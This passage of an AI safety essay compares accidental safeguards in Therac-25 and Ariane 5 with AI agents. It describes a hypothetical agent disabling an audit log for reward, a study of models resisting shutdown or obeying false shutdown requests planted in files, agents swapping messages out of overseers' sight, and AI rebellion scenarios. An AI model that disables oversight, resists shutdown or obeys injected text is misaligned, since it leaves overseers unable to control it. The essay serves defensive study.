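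The shared software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets after an operator entered the beam's type and energy. If the operator changed the entry and finished within those eight seconds, a fault caused one part of the software to use the new entry while another kept the old one. The Therac-20's protective circuits then prevented the beam from turning on, but nothing prevented it on the Therac-25, and two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses.

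Signs of the fault had appeared on the Therac-20 for years. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using it, and then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist there, Frank Borger, finally connected this to the students' unusual ways of editing their entries, and then to the software. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines, and the company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors.

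The Therac-20's hardware was only partly an accidental safeguard, because engineers had installed it for safety but nobody knew it was protecting patients from this fault. A log of blown fuses, with a rule that someone must find the cause of each, could have revealed this before AECL left the hardware out.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was software that the rocket's guidance units shared with those of Ariane 4. An error occurred when the software tried to convert a number to a format that was too small to hold it.

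Engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected only four, because they did not want to use more than 80 percent of the computer's capacity and believed that the other three could not get too large. One of those three depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The variable exceeded its limit, and both guidance units shut down.

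The missing protection was a shortcut, and Ariane 4's slower sideways acceleration was the accidental safeguard that made it harmless. The engineers did not give their reasons in the source code, and the volume of other documentation hid those reasons from outside reviewers. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. Investigators later simulated the flight with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

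The Inquiry Board recommended that every critical device come with a "declaration of limitation". Here, one line giving the highest horizontal velocity the software could handle would have been enough, if someone had compared it with the new trajectory.

### A procedure for AI agents

Developers can look for similar dependencies in an AI agent before they upgrade it:

1. List the agent's simplifications and the reason for each, including those that only save computing. The list should cover horizons, sample sizes, memory, and limits on tools.
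2. Relax each shortcut alone in a contained test, such as a simulation with no connection to real systems, and keep everything else fixed.
3. Relax the shortcuts in pairs, because one may hide the effect of another. Ten shortcuts make 45 pairs.
4. Plot what the agent actually does and causes, as well as its measured reward. In the Camera Dropbox sweep, measured reward rose when the agent began to block the camera.
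5. Test several values of each shortcut, including some beyond those planned for the next version, since behaviour may change suddenly at a threshold.
6. Look for outer loops and tools that could supply what a shortcut removes.

The last step is easy to overlook. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate exchanged messages by writing files to a software service they could all use.

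### A worked example

Suppose an agent manages a warehouse and earns reward for recorded profit. It has a discount factor of γ = 0.9, runs 1,000 rollouts for each option, and ignores any outcome whose estimated probability is below 1 percent. The developers chose all three settings to save computation or to keep the agent's behaviour steady.

The agent can switch off the warehouse's audit log, but it would lose 3 units of reward by doing so. Switching the log off creates a 1 in 5,000 chance that, 100 steps later, an uncorrected billing error will credit the agent with 100,000 units that the company never earned. With γ = 0.9, even a certain credit would be worth only 2.7 units now, so the agent leaves the log on. With γ = 0.99, a certain credit would be worth about 36,600 units now. At its true probability, it is worth 7.3 units, which is more than the 3 units the agent would lose.

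The developers test the agent in a simulated warehouse. They raise γ to 0.99, increase the rollouts to 100,000, and remove the probability floor, first separately and then in combination.

| What the developers relax | How often the agent switches off the log |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Practically never |
| Discount factor | Practically never |
| Rollouts | Practically never |
| Probability floor | Practically never |
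| Discount factor and rollouts | Practically never |
| Rollouts and probability floor | Practically never |
| Discount factor and probability floor | 18% of decisions |
| All three | 99.8% of decisions |

The discount factor and the floor each prevent the failure, so it appears only when both are removed. Relaxing the shortcuts only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. Once both are gone, the number of rollouts determines how often the failure happens. With 1,000 rollouts, only 18 percent of decisions have at least one rollout containing the billing error. With 100,000, the error nearly always appears often enough to make switching off the log look worthwhile.

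The range of γ values tested also matters. With the floor removed and 1,000 rollouts, the failure rate jumps from under 2 percent to 18 percent when γ passes about 0.966. Testers who raised γ only to 0.95 would have missed this jump. With 100,000 rollouts the threshold is higher, near 0.981, because the agent no longer overestimates the chance of the error. More rollouts therefore make the agent safer at γ = 0.97 but more dangerous at γ = 0.99.

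Measured reward would probably not reveal the failure. Switching off the log raises reward by 17 units on average, but nearly all of that gain comes from the rare credit. In 100 test runs with the log off, there is a 98 percent chance that the credit never appears and the testers see only a loss of 3 units. Counting how often the log is off would work better. If the failure rate is 18 percent, testers have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in 15 decisions. If the failure occurs once in 1,000 decisions, they need about 3,000 decisions for the same chance.

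A tool could bypass all three shortcuts. The company might add a forecasting program that estimates the long-run profit from each action and include the forecast in the agent's immediate reward. An accurate forecast for switching off the log would show a gain of 17 units, available at once and with no small probability attached. The agent would then switch off the log, even though its own settings hadn't changed.

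An outer loop could have the same effect more slowly. If the company ran many copies of the agent, and a quirk led 5,000 of them to switch off the log, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of those received the credit. That copy would have by far the highest recorded profit. If the company replaced its worst copies with its best every year, it would then spread the quirk, much as population-based training spread cooperation among Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted agents.

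Developers of language models can vary memory, tools and reasoning budgets in this way, though not a model's need to reason in visible text.

### What ShutdownMod measures

The procedure also needs a test for each failure that matters. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for resistance to shutdown, which developers can apply to almost any task. The test cuts off a recording of an agent at work, adds a request to shut down, and measures how a model responds. The model can use a digital signature to check whether the request comes from its operator.

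They tested seven models on 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two sets of programming and computer tasks, and on 50 real conversations with software developers. They tried six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of trials on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent on the developers' conversations.

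The rates behind these averages vary widely. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9 percent of the time on SWE-bench Verified but 11.7 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench 2, so a developer who tested it only on the first would have had little reason to expect the second result. Noncompliance also varied with when the request arrived, but not in a consistent direction. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6 percent early in the recordings to 6.1 percent near the end, while Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent.

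Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials without the signature check. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent for Qwen and from zero to 23 percent for Claude Fable 5. In most of the additional cases of non-compliance on the two benchmarks, the model kept working without mentioning the request.

Without the check, a low rate of resistance did not always mean a model was safer. The researchers hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely resisted genuine requests, obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones, while Qwen obeyed none. A developer who tracked only resistance would have preferred Gemini, even though almost anyone could stop it.

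Biyani and colleagues did not relax any shortcut in the models, but their recordings are reusable, so developers could run the same trials before and after they lengthen a model's memory or give it a new tool. The main limitation is that another model may have produced the recording. The trials therefore measure how a model responds to a request, and would probably miss a model that had prepared in advance to avoid shutdown. Developers can also add cases from their own experience. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI now builds some of its tests from incidents in deployment.

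### When small changes are harmless

Nobody can repeat every test after every small change, so it would help to know when a harmless agent stays harmless. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves two results about agents that do not resist shutdown. The paper allows for agents that are safe for incidental reasons, and mentions a high discount rate as one reason an objective might encourage shutdown.

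Their first result is about agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. It assumes an environment where every policy within ε of the best possible value shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. In any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best value shuts down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps, as long as it does not "play dead". If ε = 1 and *N* = 20, for example, an agent in the similar environment that is within 0.5 of the best value and does not play dead shuts down in fewer than 21 steps. Two environments are similar if their rewards are close and the same kinds of action lead to the same kinds of result.

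An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles being switched off but that it can leave, such as a standby mode from which it can wake itself. Gunter and colleagues show that adding such a state can produce an agent that never shuts down, even when the change to the environment is arbitrarily small. A test that cannot distinguish standby from off would not detect this.

The second result covers models whose behaviour is a fixed, smooth function of their input, including language models. It limits how quickly the probability of not shutting down can grow as inputs move away from those tested. It does not apply to a new version with different training, because the model has to stay the same.

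Both results apply only to small changes, and many upgrades are large. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the effective horizon ten times as long. An agent may also be so close to a threshold that a small change reverses its choice. In the off-switch example, working until the power goes off beats disabling the switch by 0.9 units at γ = 0.5 but by only 0.2 units at γ = 0.7, so a much smaller change in the rewards would reverse the choice at γ = 0.7. Developers should therefore record what the agent chose and by what margin.

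### Naming the shortcut in a safety case

Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody undoes them by accident in a later version. In a safety case, developers can do this by stating the shortcut as an assumption and saying what happens if it stops being true. An entry for the warehouse agent might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
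| Claim | The agent leaves the audit log on |
| Assumptions | γ is at most 0.95, and the probability floor is at least 1 percent |
| Evidence | Failures appeared only when both limits were relaxed; without the floor, they became common at γ ≈ 0.966 |
| Monitoring | Daily check of both settings, weekly test of how long the agent will wait for a reward |
| Review | Before any change to the settings, reward, tools, billing system or number of copies |
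| If a limit fails | The agent stops until a named person has reviewed the case |

The developers run the weekly test because the settings may not show how far ahead the agent looks. In a simulation, they can offer it a choice between 1 unit of reward now and 10 units later. An agent with γ = 0.9 will wait up to 21 steps for the larger reward, and one with γ = 0.95 will wait up to 44. If the agent waits 60 steps, something has lengthened its horizon, perhaps an outer loop, even if its discount factor is still 0.9.

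The US Air Force has long required something similar from companies that build its space systems. Leveson and Turner write that each company must list the operating limits that prevent accidents, update the list when a relevant design or operating condition changes, and report earlier failures in other systems that use similar hardware. Such a rule for software would have directed AECL's attention to the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner thought the full programme impractical for commercial products, but suggested that governments could require manufacturers to give users similar information.

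AI companies have begun to adopt parts of this approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers would review each case, and each would have a veto.

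OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞 summarises them as four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

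All four layers are deliberate. The policy comes closest to tracking an accidental safeguard in its rules on monitoring, since OpenAI evaluates, during training and before release, how easy a model is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor when, for example, it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. A safety case could also specify how much the monitoring depends on this, and at what level of visible reasoning the company would stop relying on it.

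Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must update its framework if a model's capabilities change materially or a new integration raises risk, and must review it at least every 12 months. A yearly review would be far too slow when a software update can relax a shortcut in an afternoon. The rule about new integrations is more useful, because connecting a forecasting program to the warehouse agent would trigger it if someone recognised the risk.

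### Pressures to remove a limit

Safeguards cost money and can slow work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that a flagged process stops if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Stopping by default is safer than continuing, but each false alarm that staff do not clear in time interrupts work and gives them a reason to ask for a looser rule.

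Keeping a shortcut for safety involves a similar sacrifice, although the company may see it as a missed improvement instead of an expense. Competition makes the sacrifice harder to accept. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to meet safety requirements before continuing, and suggested using perplexity, together with other tests, to judge when a model has reached one. Since models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps, reaching such a threshold could also be a sign that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

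Routine upgrades may be the most common way to lose an accidental safeguard, because nobody has to decide to remove it. Cheaper computing allows more rollouts, and a new software package may come with different default settings. Keeping old parts can be just as risky. The software that failed on Ariane 5 was written to help restart an interrupted countdown on earlier rockets. It served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that the software would match the earlier version.

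Not every weakness is worth keeping, however. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI found its model less reliable at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training to correct this improved its alignment in those tasks. Keeping the poor memory as a safeguard would have left the model less safe. Developers need the test results to tell which weaknesses protect safety and which reduce it.

### Whether the agent would remove the limit itself

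Weak search, a probability floor and a moving horizon can each give an agent reason, by its own preferences, to remove the limit or restrict its later choices. A constant discount factor doesn't, because an agent that raised its discount factor from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 would later make sacrifices that it now considers too large.

The same question came up in a 2026 discussion about making AIs risk-averse, on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. An AI given diminishing marginal utility would value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, so it might prefer a modest, certain payment for cooperating to a gamble on rebellion.

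For example, let an AI's utility be the square root of the resources it controls, and let a rebellion have a 10 percent chance of winning 10,000 units and otherwise bring nothing. The rebellion has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the AI prefers any certain payment above 100 units. An AI that valued every unit equally would require more than 1,000. If the chance of success were 99 percent, even the risk-averse AI would require more than 9,801 units. The proposers accept this limitation and expect risk aversion to help with earlier AIs whose rebellion might well fail.

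They also consider the objection that AIs might reason their way out of risk aversion. One reader suggested replying that even researchers who once treated risk neutrality as ideal have moved away from it, citing Scott Garrabrant's work on "geometric rationality". An author responded that their proposal requires less. Garrabrant's approach gives up Independence, the principle that a preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed with a third. An AI with diminishing marginal utility can keep this principle and maximise expected utility like any ideal agent.

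The author's point gives good reason to think that such an AI would not argue itself into neutrality. In the example, changing its utility function would lead it to refuse a payment of 150 units and rebel. This would be a mistake by its present utility function, which values the payment at 12.2 and the rebellion at only 10. But the argument works only if the AI really has this utility function. Training might instead produce a habit of caution alongside goals that are not cautious at all, and the AI could then come to see the habit as an obstacle.

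Another reader worried that risk-averse AIs would give no early warning, because only those sure to win would rebel. The reply was that an AI that accepted payment for revealing that it was misaligned would provide a similar warning without the damage.

### A second, independent safeguard

If developers miss an accidental safeguard, or lose one they knew about, a second safeguard can prevent harm until they notice the problem. It helps most if whatever removes the first leaves the second in place. Ariane 5 carried a spare guidance unit to protect against random faults, but both units ran the same software, so a design error made them fail within about 0.05 seconds of each other.

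In the warehouse, the discount factor and the probability floor are safeguards that can each prevent the failure alone. Yet a single new planning package could change both, and the forecasting program bypasses both. A much more independent safeguard would be to require a physical key, which only the company's accountant can use, to switch off the log. The upgrades to the agent's planning would not affect the key, although a more capable agent might learn to persuade the accountant.

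OpenAI took a similar approach after one of its research models gained limited internet access in September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the company added access blocks in two independent layers. Such independence can also disappear gradually. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

People who think the first safeguard is enough may see the second as waste. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock to its Therac-25, and the manufacturer, AECL, called it redundant. After the Tyler accidents, AECL's own plan to fix the machine included a new circuit that would shut off the beam independently of the software.

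A second safeguard can also hide the loss of the first, as the Therac-20's circuits hid the software fault. The second safeguard should therefore record each time it acts, and someone should have to explain each instance. If the warehouse agent sends the accountant a request to switch off the log and the accountant refuses, no harm has occurred, but the developers should find out why the agent has started making such requests.
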